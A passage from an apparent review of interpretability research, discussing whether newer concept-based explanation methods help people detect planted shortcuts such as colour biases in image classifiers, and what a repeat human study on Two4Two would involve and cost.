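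The best way to test this reply is to repeat the older experiments with newer methods. The 2024 competition did this for the planted associations, using the same network and questions. The best result improved, but the style associations still went undetected. Geng and colleagues reused an older type of test and found a clear improvement over ACE and CRAFT in two of three scenarios, though only for predicting answers. These results are evidence of progress, mostly for cues that a method can show as an object or a region.

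No published study seems to have repeated the two experiments most relevant to concept-level explanations, either by testing a newer concept method on Two4Two with human readers or by again comparing people who know about possible shortcuts with people who do not, as Adebayo and colleagues did. More faithful concepts would not necessarily change either result. Readers would still have to separate colour from shape within a highlighted animal and choose what matters from a possibly long list. Most people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study wanted no more than 32 concepts.

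Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a new study. Sixt and colleagues published their generator, network, tutorial videos and study design, and estimated in 2022 that comparing one new explanation method with the sorted pictures would cost about £1,400. A new study could add a second network that ignores colour, to test whether readers report a colour bias even when there is none.
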